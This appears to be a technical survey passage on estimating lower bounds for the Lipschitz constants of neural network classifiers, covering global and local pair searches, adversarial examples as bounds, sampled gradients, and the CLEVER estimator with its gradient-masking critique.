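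For two MNIST images at a distance of 8, certified with radius 1.58, the lower bound is already at least 39 per cent of the upper bound. At the same distance with the CIFAR-10 radius of 0.14, the guarantee is only 3.5 per cent, so a tight lower bound depends almost entirely on the search.

Without a search, pairs of images tend to give weak bounds. Khromov and Singh trained a small ReLU network on MNIST1D, a variant of MNIST with only 40 numbers per input. They compared the largest quotient over all pairs of training inputs with the steepest slope at any single training input, both computed for the whole output vector. At the end of training, the largest quotient was 8.8 and the steepest slope was 19.4, so the bound from pairs was less than half the true Lipschitz constant. This was a single training run, but the pairs gave the smaller value at all eight points in training where they compared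 the two. Checking every pair also takes a lot of computation for large datasets. The 10,000 test images of MNIST form almost 50 million pairs.

A search can also start from random inputs instead of test images. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) describes such a search on a modified attention layer that has a finite Lipschitz constant. The search changes a single input to maximise the layer's slope there. It uses 50 random starts, each of which draws a scale between 0 and 10, then draws every input number at random within that scale. Varying the scale worked better than keeping it fixed.

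The spread of results across restarts also hints at how thorough the search was. In the attention experiment, the five best results varied noticeably under one distance measure, which the paper takes as a sign that the search was difficult and the lower bound possibly loose. If the best results nearly agree, more restarts of the same kind probably won't raise the bound much, though all the restarts may have missed the same steep region. Leino and colleagues report only the largest value from their 100 starts, so readers can't check this spread.

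### Which classes to compare

The objective includes only margins that involve the class $j$ predicted at $x_1$. For Tiny-ImageNet, this reduces the number of margins to compare at each step from 19,900 to 199. The restriction also matches the certificate in the previous section. For an input $x$ where the network predicts $j$, the proof uses only quotients between $x$ and other inputs for margins that involve $j$. A steep change in the dog–ship margin between two images that the network classifies as cats therefore can't invalidate any certificate.

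The restriction can still make the lower bound smaller than necessary, because $K_{ij}$ covers all pairs of inputs, whatever the network predicts there. Suppose that from $x_2$ to $x_1$ the cat logit rises by 3, the dog logit falls by 1 and the ship logit falls by 4. The cat–ship margin then changes by 7. But if the network predicts dog at $x_1$, the search considers only the dog–cat margin, which changes by 4, and the dog–ship margin, which changes by 3.

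Dropping the restriction would add almost no computation. The largest change in any margin is the largest change in a logit minus the smallest, here $3-(-4)=7$, so it can be found without checking every pair of classes. The restricted value is at least half of this, because the change in logit $j$ lies between the two extremes and so differs from one of them by at least half the range.

The restriction can also make the objective jump when $x_1$ crosses a decision boundary and the predicted class changes. If the search was increasing the cat–ship quotient and the prediction at $x_1$ changes from cat to dog, this quotient no longer counts, and the objective may fall. The earlier value remains a valid lower bound, which is another reason to record the largest quotient of each run rather than the last. Fixing $j$ at the start of the run avoids the jumps and is equally valid.

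The class $i$ can also change during the search, but this does no such harm, because while $j$ stays the same, the search switches to another class only when that class has the larger quotient. Hu and colleagues saw similar switching when they trained GloRo Nets. In the first 100 epochs (passes through the training set), the closest rival class changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30 per cent of Tiny-ImageNet inputs and about 10 per cent of CIFAR-10 inputs. They suspected that this made training less efficient, because pushing one rival away could let another come closer. The search for lower bounds avoids this problem because it records an increase in one quotient and keeps it whatever happens to the others.

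A switch can still slow the search briefly. At its default settings, Adam bases the direction of each step mainly on the last ten or so gradients, and just after a switch most of these belong to the previous class. The search can also settle on the wrong class. If the cat–dog quotient is 4 and the cat–ship quotient is 3.9, the search increases the cat–dog quotient, even if the cat–ship quotient could have reached 10 from the same starting pair.

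Searching separately for every pair of classes avoids both problems and gives a lower bound for each $K_{ij}$, which we can compare with the upper bound for the same two classes. It takes less compute to run one search and keep a table of the largest quotient found so far for every pair of classes. The logits at $x_1$ and $x_2$ are enough to update the whole table at each step. Most entries will be weaker bounds than those from separate searches, because the search changes the images only to increase one of the quotients.

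### Inputs outside the pixel range

The test images have pixel values between 0 and 1, but the global search of Leino and colleagues does not keep pixels in that range. They describe projecting inputs back into the permitted region only for their local search, which confines both inputs to a ball. With Adam's default learning rate of 0.001, a pixel moves by roughly 0.001 per step as long as its gradient keeps the same sign. It can cross the whole range in about 1,000 steps, and 7,500 steps could take it far outside.

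The search can include inputs that are not valid images if the purpose is to test the layer-product bound, which also covers such inputs. But a steep pair with pixel values of $-2$ does not show that the network is steep on valid images. To restrict the search to valid images, one can set every negative pixel to 0 and every pixel above 1 to 1 after each step. The resulting lower bound applies both to the constant over valid images and to the global constant, which is at least as large.

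Suppose the upper bound is 10, the unrestricted search finds 8, and the restricted search finds 5. The global constant then lies between 8 and 10, but the constant over valid images could be between 5 and 10. Reporting only the 8 would make the upper bound look nearly exact, even though it could be twice the constant over valid images.

If a function has no finite Lipschitz constant, the lower bound from an unrestricted search can keep rising for as long as the search runs. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* shows this for the standard attention layer, where the largest slope found kept growing during the search. The paper also proves that the layer has no finite constant, which the search alone could not establish because the slope might have levelled off later. ReLU and MinMax networks always have a finite constant because they consist of finitely many linear pieces.

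### Step size

The gradient formulas contain the factor $1/r$, so the gradient can become very large as the two inputs approach each other. The gradient is also proportional to the scale of the logits, although this scale doesn't affect which pairs are steepest. If each step is proportional to the gradient, a step size that suits a GloRo Net could be far too large for an ordinary network with much steeper logits.

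Adam largely removes this problem by dividing each pixel's gradient by its recent typical size, so that a constant factor cancels. The same settings can then be used for all the networks being compared. *CLIP* (Bungert, Raab and colleagues, 2021) runs a similar search during training, but multiplies the gradient by the current quotient instead.

Adam's steps can still be too large at the end of a search. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image move by 0.001, the image moves by a distance of 0.055. Two images only 0.05 apart could then move past each other in a single step. A learning rate that shrinks during the run allows large movements at the beginning and fine adjustments later. The best initial rate depends on the problem. The attention experiment used 0.1, a hundred times Adam's default, but its inputs could start as far as 10 from zero in every coordinate.

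### Cost

Each step requires a forward pass on each of the two images to compute the logits, and a backward pass on each to compute the gradients. The number of classes has little effect on the computation needed, because one forward pass gives all the logits for an image and only the largest quotient needs a backward pass. With 100 starting pairs and 7,500 steps per pair, the search needs 1.5 million forward passes and as many backward passes.

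The search requires about as many passes as 30 epochs of training on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Leino and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 GloRo Net for 800 epochs, so the search adds about 4 per cent to the computation needed to train the network. On their graphics card, an epoch took 1.8 seconds for an ordinary network and 6.9 seconds for the GloRo Net, whose training also included updating its upper bound at every step. Thirty epochs would therefore take about one to three and a half minutes. The search would probably take somewhat longer than one minute, because all 100 pairs together form a batch of only 200 images, which uses the hardware less efficiently.

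Searching every pair of classes separately is practical only for small problems. For CIFAR-10, it would multiply the computation by 45, to the equivalent of 1,350 epochs, which is more than the original training took. For Tiny-ImageNet, with 100,000 training images, one search is equivalent to 15 epochs, so searching all 19,900 pairs of classes would be equivalent to almost 300,000. At the 10.7 seconds per epoch that an ordinary network took, this would take about 37 days on the graphics card.

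## Local lower bounds around a given input

The steepest pair found by a global search may be far from any real input, so Leino and colleagues also ran a local search, which confines both inputs to the ball of radius $\epsilon$ around a test image $x_0$. Each run gives a lower bound on the margin's local Lipschitz constant in that ball.

### The search inside a ball

The objective is the same difference quotient as before, with two constraints:

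$$\max_{x_1,\,x_2}\;\max_{i\neq j}\;q_{ij}(x_1,x_2)\qquad\text{subject to}\quad \|x_1-x_0\|_2\le\epsilon,\;\;\|x_2-x_0\|_2\le\epsilon.$$

Here $j$ is the class that the network predicts at $x_0$. Since $x_0$ is fixed, $j$ is too, and the objective cannot jump as it does in the global search when $x_1$ crosses a decision boundary.

Both inputs start at random test images, which usually lie far outside the ball. After each Adam step, the search projects them back into it. An input $x$ outside the ball moves to the nearest point inside,

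$$x_0+\epsilon\,\frac{x-x_0}{\|x-x_0\|_2},$$

and an input already inside stays where it is. On MNIST with $\epsilon=1.58$, an image at distance 8 from $x_0$ becomes a blend of about 80 per cent $x_0$ and 20 per cent the other image. The first projection therefore usually puts both inputs on the surface of the ball, and the search continues from there until it has taken 5,000 steps. A program that records the largest quotient must ignore the starting pair, because a quotient between inputs outside the ball says nothing about the local constant.

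Adam's default step size is large relative to the smaller balls. On CIFAR-10, the step of 0.055 from the earlier example is almost 40 per cent of the radius of 0.14. The corresponding step on MNIST is less than 2 per cent of the radius of 1.58. A smaller learning rate might therefore raise the local lower bounds on CIFAR-10.

### The mean over 100 inputs

Leino and colleagues ran the search around 100 random test images and reported the mean result. Each result is a lower bound on the constant in its own ball, so the reported mean is a lower bound on the mean of the 100 true local constants. It is therefore also a lower bound on the largest of them, but it may exceed the constant around an individual image.

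The mean also does not show how the values are spread. Suppose one network has a local constant of 1 around 99 images and 101 around the last, while another has a constant of 2 around all 100. Both means are 2. If every margin is 1.5 and the radius is 1, the first network's constants certify 99 images and the second's certify none, but the first network may be extremely fragile at the remaining image. Reporting the largest value and a few percentiles beside the mean would show this difference without estimating any more constants.

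A sample of 100 images can also miss the worst inputs, just as 100 restarts of the global search can miss the steepest region. Searching around all 10,000 test images would take 100 million forward and 100 million backward passes, equivalent to 2,000 epochs of training on CIFAR-10.

Failed searches matter more here than in the global case, where one success among 100 starts is enough. Every local search that stops too early lowers the mean. If the true constants are all equal, and half the searches find the true value while the other half find only 50 per cent of it, the mean is 25 per cent too low. The published procedure uses one starting pair for each ball, so restarts within a ball would be a simple improvement.

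### Two local constants

Researchers use the name "local Lipschitz constant" for two different quantities. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, take the supremum over all pairs of inputs in the ball, as Leino and colleagues do. So does *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025), with a different norm. Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, instead keep one input fixed at the centre. For a margin, their definition gives

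$$A_{ij}(x_0,\epsilon)=\sup_{0<\|x-x_0\|_2\le\epsilon}\frac{|g_{ij}(x)-g_{ij}(x_0)|}{\|x-x_0\|_2}.$$

We can call this the anchored constant. It is at most the local constant over all pairs, because those pairs include every pair that contains $x_0$.

The anchored constant is enough to certify the prediction at $x_0$. The earlier proof of the certificate only compares $x_0$ with perturbed inputs, so it still holds with $A_{ij}(x_0,\epsilon)$ in place of $K_{ij}$. Avant and Morgansen prove the corresponding result for the whole logit vector, with the factor $\sqrt2$ from the earlier certificate.

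The margin with three slopes from the previous section shows how the two constants differ. Subtracting 2.25 from it everywhere changes no quotient and gives a margin of 2 at the input 2.5 and 0.25 at the input 1.5. For $x_0=2.5$ and $\epsilon=1$, the ball contains the inputs from 1.5 to 3. The function has slope 3 between 1.5 and 2, so the local constant over all pairs is 3. The steepest quotient that includes $x_0$ is between 1.5 and 2.5, so the anchored constant is $(2-0.25)/1=1.75$. The margin of 2 at $x_0$ exceeds 1.75 but not 3, so the anchored constant certifies the prediction and the local constant over all pairs does not.

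A pair search in this ball could find a quotient of 3, which is larger than the anchored constant. This quotient would be a valid lower bound on the local constant over all pairs, so no certificate based on that constant could succeed here, though one based on the anchored constant still might. To bound the anchored constant from below, the search must fix one input at $x_0$ and move only the other. The resulting quotient is a lower bound on both constants.

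The local constant over all pairs and the anchored constant can differ by any factor. Suppose a margin is flat except for a rise of 0.1 over a distance of 0.001, at a distance of about 1 from $x_0$. The local constant over all pairs is then at least 100, but the anchored constant is about 0.1. Asante and colleagues prove that an input can have an arbitrarily large margin and still lie in a ball with an arbitrarily large local constant. They conclude that a large margin can hide an unstable neighbourhood. That is correct if "unstable" means steep, but a steep change of 0.1 cannot reverse the sign of a margin of 10, so it does not change the predicted class.

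### Adversarial examples as lower bounds

Because an adversarial attack moves only one of the two inputs, its result gives a lower bound on the anchored constant. Suppose a network predicts class $j$ at $x_0$ with a lead of $m$ over class $i$. An attack finds an input $x'$ at distance $d$ where the network predicts $i$, which leads $j$ by $m'\ge0$. The margin $g_{ij}$ has changed from $m$ to $-m'$, so

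$$K_{ij}\;\ge\;\frac{m+m'}{d}\;\ge\;\frac{m}{d}.$$

The same bound holds for both local constants on any ball around $x_0$ with a radius of at least $d$.

For example, suppose a network gives an image the logits 5 for cat and 3 for dog. After a perturbation of norm 0.4, the logits are 3.6 for cat and 4 for dog, so the network predicts dog. Because the prediction changes, the original margin of 2 is enough to show that the cat–dog constant $K_{ij}$ is at least $2/0.4=5$. Including the dog's new lead of 0.4 raises the lower bound to $2.4/0.4=6$, so an upper bound of 5.5 on this constant must be false. The attack shows that the prediction is not robust at radius 0.4. The lower bound of 6 also shows that no certificate using $K_{ij}$ can give a radius above $2/6$, or about 0.33.

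Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, prove a similar inequality for the Lipschitz constant $L$ of the whole output vector. If $q(x)$ is the lead of the predicted class over the runner-up, then

$$L\ge\frac{q(x_0)+q(x')}{\sqrt2\,d}.$$

This bound follows from the inequality for $K_{ij}$, since $K_{ij}\le\sqrt2L$ and the leads $m$ and $m'$ are at least as large as the leads over the runners-up. In the cat–dog example, if cat and dog have the two highest logits at both inputs, the bound gives $L\ge4.24$.

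An attack that fails to change the prediction can still give a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant. If it lowers the margin from 2 to 0.5 at a distance of 0.14, dividing the change in margin by the distance gives a lower bound of 10.7. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) compares certified local upper bounds with the share of predictions that attacks change at the same radii. The quotients from those attacks would allow a more direct comparison, because they are lower bounds on the same kind of constant.

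Attacks usually give weaker lower bounds than a search for the largest quotient, because they are designed to lower the margin. In the three-slope example, an attack from $x_0=2.5$ first reaches a margin of zero at about 1.42, where the quotient is 1.85. The largest anchored quotient is 2.17, at the input 1. If the attack continues to 0 to make the margin as negative as possible, the quotient falls to 1.7.

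### Measuring smoothness by gradient ascent

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, used an anchored search to study why robust networks tend to be less accurate. They showed that this trade-off need not come from the data. In CIFAR-10, any two training images with different labels differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel value, almost seven times the usual attack radius of 0.031. They proved that when classes are separated like this, a classifier with a small local Lipschitz constant around the data can be both accurate and robust. They then measured how far trained networks were from such a classifier.

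For each test image $x_k$, their search looked for a nearby image $x'$ that maximises

$$\frac{\|f(x_k)-f(x')\|_1}{\|x_k-x'\|_\infty}.$$

The numerator is the sum of the absolute changes in the network's outputs, and the denominator is the largest change in any single input value. The search took ten gradient steps of size $\epsilon/5$ and kept $x'$ within distance $\epsilon$ of $x_k$. Yang and colleagues averaged the results over the test set and called the average the "empirical Lipschitz constant". In the terms used here, this average is a lower bound on the mean anchored constant of the output vector.

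The following table gives their results for a 40-layer network on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. The accuracy under attack is for a ten-step attack with $\epsilon=0.031$.

| Training method | Test accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Mean quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8 | 0.0 | 425.7 |
| Locally linear regularisation | 91.4 | 22.1 | 94.7 |
| Gradient regularisation | 80.7 | 21.3 | 28.5 |
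| Adversarial training | 83.5 | 43.5 | 26.2 |
| TRADES, $\beta=1$ | 85.0 | 43.7 | 28.0 |
| TRADES, $\beta=6$ | 84.5 | 48.6 | 13.1 |

Adversarial training trains the network on attacked images. TRADES adds a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for differences between the outputs for an image and for a perturbed copy. The two regularisation methods penalise steep or strongly curved loss functions. On Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the mean quotient fell from 32,229 with ordinary training to 201 with TRADES at $\beta=6$, and accuracy under attack rose from 7.9 to 82.1 per cent.

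Yang and colleagues concluded that robustness mostly goes with local smoothness, and the contrast with ordinary training supports this. Among the smoother networks, however, the relation is loose. Gradient regularisation and TRADES with $\beta=1$ have almost the same mean quotient on CIFAR-10, but the TRADES network is twice as accurate under attack. One reason may be that robustness also depends on the margins, which the quotient does not measure. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

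They also tested dropout, which lowered the mean quotient for TRADES with $\beta=6$ from 13.1 to 8.1 and raised accuracy under attack from 48.6 to 52.3 per cent. For adversarial training on CIFAR-10, dropout raised the quotient from 26.2 to 31.6 and left accuracy under attack almost unchanged.

These quotients are not comparable with those of Leino and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, the Euclidean length of a perturbation can be up to 55 times its largest change to any single coordinate, so the choice of norm alone can change a quotient by that factor. The numerator also includes changes that all the outputs share. These changes leave the margins unaffected, so a large quotient gives no lower bound on any $K_{ij}$.

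*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (Li and Yu, 2022) reused the measure and, for its chosen setting, reported a "lower bound" of 20.3, found by minimising the quotient, and an "upper bound" of 260.1, found by maximising it. The 260.1 is therefore an empirical lower bound on the mean anchored constant, and the true mean may be larger.

### Cheaper local probes

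Several studies from 2026 measure local steepness with much less computation. Asante and colleagues compute one quotient between each training image and a randomly altered copy, then use adversarial training only on the images with the largest quotients. They prove that this quotient cannot exceed the local constant if the copy lies inside the ball. But their alterations include mirroring the image and erasing parts of it, which usually move the copy far outside the balls that certificates cover. The quotient is then not a lower bound on the constant in a small ball, though it can still rank images.

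Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, add Gaussian noise to training images and penalise the network when the quotient between an image and its noisy copy exceeds a chosen limit. They call the resulting robustness empirical because the samples cannot prove that the limit holds everywhere. Random noise is a particularly weak test for a single margin. If the margin is linear around a CIFAR-10 image, the slope in a random direction is on average only about one seventieth of the slope along the gradient, which is the steepest direction.

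Zhang and colleagues detect adversarial examples using one attack per input. The simpler of their two detectors attacks the image, estimates a local constant from the change in its lead, and rejects the image if the lead is too small for that constant. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, both detectors rejected every adversarial example tested within the radius, but the estimated constant was large enough to prove only 62 to 82 per cent of these rejections correct. Taking the largest estimate from several attacks increased the proven share by up to 34.8 percentage points, but required more computation and led to more clean images being rejected. Even with a single attack per image, one detector rejected 93.6 per cent of clean images at radius 0.5. Checking whether an estimate is large enough also requires the attacker's original image, which a deployed detector does not have.

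## Gradient norms, data samples and extreme-value estimates

Besides a pair search, one can obtain an empirical lower bound on a Lipschitz constant by measuring the length of the gradient at single inputs or by comparing existing images without changing them. Another method, CLEVER, estimates the constant itself by extrapolating from sampled gradients, and its estimate can be too high or too low.

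### Gradients and quotients have the same supremum

Take a smooth margin $g$ on a convex domain, which is one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The full input space is convex, and so are the set of valid pixel values and any ball around an image. On such a domain,

$$\sup_{x_1\neq x_2}\frac{|g(x_1)-g(x_2)|}{\|x_1-x_2\|_2}=\sup_x\|\nabla g(x)\|_2.$$

To prove this, we first show that no quotient exceeds the steepest gradient, using the same integral as Hein and Andriushchenko's certificate. With $r=\|x_1-x_2\|_2$ and $u=(x_1-x_2)/r$ as before, the change in the margin is

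$$g(x_1)-g(x_2)=\int_0^r\nabla g(x_2+su)\cdot u\,ds.$$

The integral is at most $r$ times the largest gradient norm on the segment, and dividing by $r$ gives the first half of the proof.

For the second half, suppose we move a small distance $t$ along the gradient from any point inside the domain where the gradient is not zero. As $t$ shrinks, the quotient between the old and new points approaches the gradient norm at the old point. The supremum of the quotients is therefore at least every gradient norm inside the domain. Including points on the edge does not raise the supremum of the gradient norms, because points just inside have almost the same gradient.

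The first half fails if the domain has gaps. Suppose the domain is the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, and $g$ is 0 on the first and 5 on the second. The gradient is zero everywhere, but the quotient between 1 and 2 is 5. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) states the equality for any open set, but its proof also uses an integral along the segment, so the set must be convex.

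### Improving the result of a pair search

The integral also shows that for every pair of inputs with quotient $q$, the gradient norm is at least $q$ somewhere on the segment between them, since otherwise the average slope could not reach $q$. The gradient norm there may be much larger than $q$, because the gradient also includes slopes at right angles to the segment. If $g(a,b)=3a+4b$ and the two inputs differ only in $a$, the quotient is 3 but the gradient norm is 5.

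Computing gradients at points along the segment is therefore worthwhile after a pair search. A hundred points take a hundred forward and backward passes, compared with 15,000 of each for one run of the global search. The points could still miss a short steep stretch. Repeatedly halving the segment and keeping the steeper half, however, cannot make the bound worse, because the quotient of a segment is the average of the quotients of its two halves, so one half is at least as steep as the whole.

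In the earlier three-slope example, the pair $(0,3)$ has quotient 1.5. Repeatedly halving the segment and keeping the steeper half gives $(0,1.5)$ with quotient 1.67, $(0.75,1.5)$ with quotient 2.33, and $(1.125,1.5)$ with quotient 3, which is the Lipschitz constant. Each halving needs only one new forward pass.

### Kinks in ReLU networks

A ReLU network has no gradient on the boundaries between its linear regions, but these boundaries have no volume and do not change the result. A segment between two inputs crosses finitely many regions, and the change in output divided by the segment's length is a weighted average of the slopes along the segment in those regions. If the segment runs along a boundary, a tiny shift moves it off and hardly changes this quotient.

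Jordan and Dimakis treat the general case with Clarke's generalised gradient. At a kink, this is the set of all limits of gradients at nearby smooth points, together with all weighted averages of those limits. For $|x|$ at 0, it contains every number from −1 to 1. An average of vectors is never longer than the longest of them, so no vector in the set is longer than the largest gradients around the kink.

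Software can nevertheless return a wrong gradient at a kink. Jordan and Dimakis give the example

$$I(x)=2x-\sigma(x)+\sigma(-x),$$

where $\sigma$ is the ReLU. This function equals $x$ everywhere, so its slope is 1. But PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, sets the slope of the ReLU at 0 to 0, and therefore computes a slope of 2 at $x=0$. Anyone who reported this gradient norm as a lower bound would be claiming twice the true constant.

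Jordan and Dimakis prove that such errors can occur only for a set of weight settings with measure zero. Networks without bias terms can be among these exceptions, since all their hidden units have a kink at the all-zero input. A difference quotient over a small step along the computed gradient is a simple check because it uses only the network's outputs.

### Why ascent on the gradient norm stalls

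The largest gradient norm gives the Lipschitz constant, so it may seem simpler to maximise that norm over a single input by gradient ascent. Luo and colleagues describe this method, using Adam, for twice-differentiable networks. The attention experiment described earlier could use it because the attention layer is smooth.

Gradient ascent on the gradient norm fails in a ReLU or MinMax network because the gradient of a margin is constant within each linear region, so the gradient of its norm is zero there. In the three-slope example, a search that starts at 0.5 measures a slope of 1 but has no gradient to follow toward the steeper slope at inputs above 1.

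Ascent on the gradient norm needs the network's second derivatives, which are zero. Searching with a pair of points that spans several regions avoids this problem, because it needs only the network's outputs and first derivatives. For example, the points 0.5 and 2.5 have a quotient of 1.875, which reflects the steep stretch between them even though neither point lies on it. The search then moves both points towards that stretch.

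One could also replace each ReLU during the search with a smooth approximation such as $\log(1+e^{\beta t})/\beta$, where a larger $\beta$ gives a closer fit. Ascent on the gradient norm then works, but the resulting norms are those of the approximate network. A lower bound for the original network requires computing its own gradient at the inputs found.

### Pairs of existing images

The simplest lower bound requires no optimisation. Bose (2022), in *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks*, trained a fully connected network on MNIST and computed the difference quotient of its output vector for many pairs of test images. The largest quotient was 18.91. The layer-product upper bound was 2,041.6, and a tighter upper bound from semidefinite programming was 800.5.

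The largest quotients are only lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant, so the upper bound of 800.5 is at most 42 times the true constant and could be much closer to it. Bose calls these quotients the "actual" Lipschitz constant and concludes, without sufficient evidence, that even the tighter upper bounds are 20 to 50 times too large.

A second experiment shows that the result depends strongly on the number of pairs. Bose divided the MNIST test images into sets, compared all pairs within each set and averaged the largest quotient from each set. The average was 15.24 for sets of 50 images (1,225 pairs per set) and 27.59 for sets of 5,000 (about 12.5 million pairs per set).

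As the sets grew, this average approached 27.93, the largest quotient in any set. This would happen whatever the true constant is, because the average and the maximum are equal when all 10,000 images form a single set. Bose interprets the agreement as convergence to the true constant, but it shows only that few test pairs remain untried. The network may be far steeper between inputs that are not test images.

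On CIFAR-10, the largest quotient for a convolutional network was 2.25 in one experiment and 19.28 in another, although the layer-product bounds were almost equal at 733 and 727. Either the two networks differed greatly in steepness or the first sample of pairs missed those with large quotients.

### Gradients at existing images

Khromov and Singh compared estimates from data pairs with estimates from gradients on the small MNIST1D classifier described earlier. Because they studied the whole output vector, they used its Jacobian, the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the individual outputs. Its norm at a given input is the greatest rate at which the output vector can change there. The table gives their results at four points in training.

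| Epoch | Largest Jacobian norm | Largest pair quotient | Quotient as share of norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.369 | 0.165 | 45% |
| 3,000 | 5.775 | 4.257 | 74% |
| 10,000 | 9.928 | 6.361 | 64% |
| 50,000 | 19.390 | 8.840 | 46% |

Between epochs 10,000 and 50,000, the Jacobian norm almost doubled while the pair quotient rose by only 39 per cent. This may be because the network became steeper mainly in small regions, and a quotient between distant images averages those regions with the flatter ones around them. Much of this change would not have been detected from the pair quotient alone.

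A difference quotient between two data points can give a larger lower bound than the gradients at those points. In the three-slope example, the quotient between 0.5 and 2.5 is 1.875, which is larger than the gradient at either point. Both methods give valid lower bounds, so one can compute both and keep the larger.

The two methods also differ in how much computation they need. Comparing all pairs among $n$ images needs only $n$ forward passes, although the number of subtractions grows with $n^2$. A gradient also needs a backward pass, and a full Jacobian needs far more computation when there are many classes. For an ImageNet classifier, the Jacobian has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. Khromov and Singh note that computing it for all 1.2 million training images takes almost as much computation as training the network. The gradient of a single margin takes much less, because it needs only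 one backward pass per image.

### Sampled gradients in quantised language models

*Fitting Is Not Enough* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) used sampled gradients to study quantisation, which reduces a model's memory use by storing its weights with fewer bits. To avoid computing huge Jacobians for LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, it took the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector representing each input token.

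On one input sequence, a few tokens had far larger gradient norms than the rest, almost all of which were below 0.02. These few tokens determined the maximum, so Xu and colleagues measured smoothness by the mean gradient norm instead. At 3 bits per weight, the gradients rose noticeably, although the loss had barely changed.

The mean gradient norm is useful for comparing versions of the same model on the same text, but it is a poor indicator of how steep the model is in its steepest region. The gradient of the loss is also an unreliable measure of how steep the logits are, because the loss is almost flat when the model gives the correct next token a probability close to 1, however quickly the logits change.

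### How far random sampling falls short

Gradients can also be sampled at random points instead of data points. Jordan and Dimakis tested this method on networks small enough for an exact solver. The largest sampled gradient norm was 42 per cent below the exact local constant for networks that distinguish the digits 1 and 7, and 33 per cent below it for networks trained on synthetic data with ten input dimensions.

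Sampling is harder in high-dimensional input spaces because almost all the volume of a ball lies near its surface. In a ball of radius 5 around a CIFAR-10 image, the chance that a uniformly random point falls within 4.95 of the centre is $0.99^{3072}$, or about 4 in 100 trillion. Even a very large sample therefore contains practically no points close to the image, where adversarial examples lie.

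### CLEVER

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tried to correct for the shortfall with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Hydrologists use it in a similar way when they infer the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Their method, CLEVER, estimates a local margin Lipschitz constant and from it the distance to the nearest adversarial example. For an image $x_0$, its predicted class and one rival class, it works as follows:

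1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball of radius $R=5$ around $x_0$.
2. Compute the norm of the margin's gradient at each point and keep the largest.
3. Repeat this 500 times to obtain 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and take its upper end-point as the estimate of the constant.
5. Divide the margin at $x_0$ by this estimate. The result, or $R$ if that is smaller, is the CLEVER score.

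The reverse Weibull distribution assigns the probability

$$G(y)=\exp\left[-\left(\frac{a-y}{b}\right)^{c}\right]$$

to a maximum of at most $y$, for $y$ below $a$. The parameters $b$ and $c$ set its scale and shape, and no value can exceed $a$. If the 500 maxima range from 4 to 5.5, the fit might place $a$ at 6. An image with a margin of 3 then has a score of 0.5.

Extreme value theory describes the largest of $n$ independent samples. If the distribution of this maximum, suitably rescaled, converges to a non-degenerate limit as $n$ grows, the limit belongs to one of three families. Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull family because it has a finite upper end-point, and the gradient norm of a Lipschitz function is bounded.

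This argument has two gaps. The maxima of some bounded quantities follow a Gumbel distribution, another of the three families. The theorem also does not strictly apply to ReLU networks, because their gradient norm takes only finitely many values in the ball. If the batches were large enough, each would contain a point from the steepest region and all the maxima would be equal.

Weng and colleagues checked the fit with a standard statistical test, and for nearly all the images it did not reject the reverse Weibull distribution. However, the test covers only the gradients they sampled. If a steep region is so small that none of the 512,000 points falls in it, the maxima can fit the distribution perfectly and still give an end-point far below the Lipschitz constant.

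The largest gradient norm in the sample remains a valid lower bound on the local constant, but extrapolating to $a$ gives only an estimate.

### Errors in both directions

Weng and colleagues' own attacks show that some of their Lipschitz estimates were too low. For the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3, 15 to 25 per cent of images, depending on the rival class, had a CLEVER score larger than the distance to an adversarial example the attacks had found. For two other ImageNet networks, the share was between 0 and 4 per cent.

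In each of these cases, the estimated constant was below the true one. A score above the attack distance $d$ means that CLEVER estimated the local constant to be less than $m/d$, where $m$ is the margin at $x_0$, but the attack proves that the constant is at least $m/d$. Weng and colleagues note that the scores exceeded the attack distances only slightly, but even a small excess makes a certificate false.

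Jordan and Dimakis compared CLEVER's estimate with the exact constants and found it 37 per cent too low for the MNIST networks and 28 per cent too high for the synthetic ones. An estimate that is 37 per cent too low gives a radius 59 per cent too large. On MNIST, CLEVER took about 60 times as long as simple random sampling, whose estimate was 42 per cent too low.

CLEVER was still a large improvement on a 1996 method by Wood and Zhang, which fits an extreme-value distribution to quotients between random pairs. For a CIFAR-10 network and random rival classes, attacks succeeded at an average distance of 0.37. The average score was 0.15 with CLEVER and 2.50 with the older method, whose estimates of the constant must therefore have been far too low. A random pair measures the slope in only one direction, which is rarely close to the steepest, while a gradient norm gives the steepest slope at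 a point.

### The dispute over gradient masking

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that a network can be fragile even if almost every sampled gradient is zero. He calls this gradient masking, meaning anything that makes gradients useless to an attacker without making the network robust.

His example adds a rounding step in front of an ordinary network. Each pixel value $x$ becomes $\lceil cx\rceil/c$, which rounds it up to a multiple of $1/c$. With $c=255$, the images look the same and the network is about as easy to fool as before. But the rounding function is flat everywhere except at its jumps, so a random sample of gradients contains only zeros. CLEVER therefore estimates a Lipschitz constant of zero and gives the network the highest possible robustness score.

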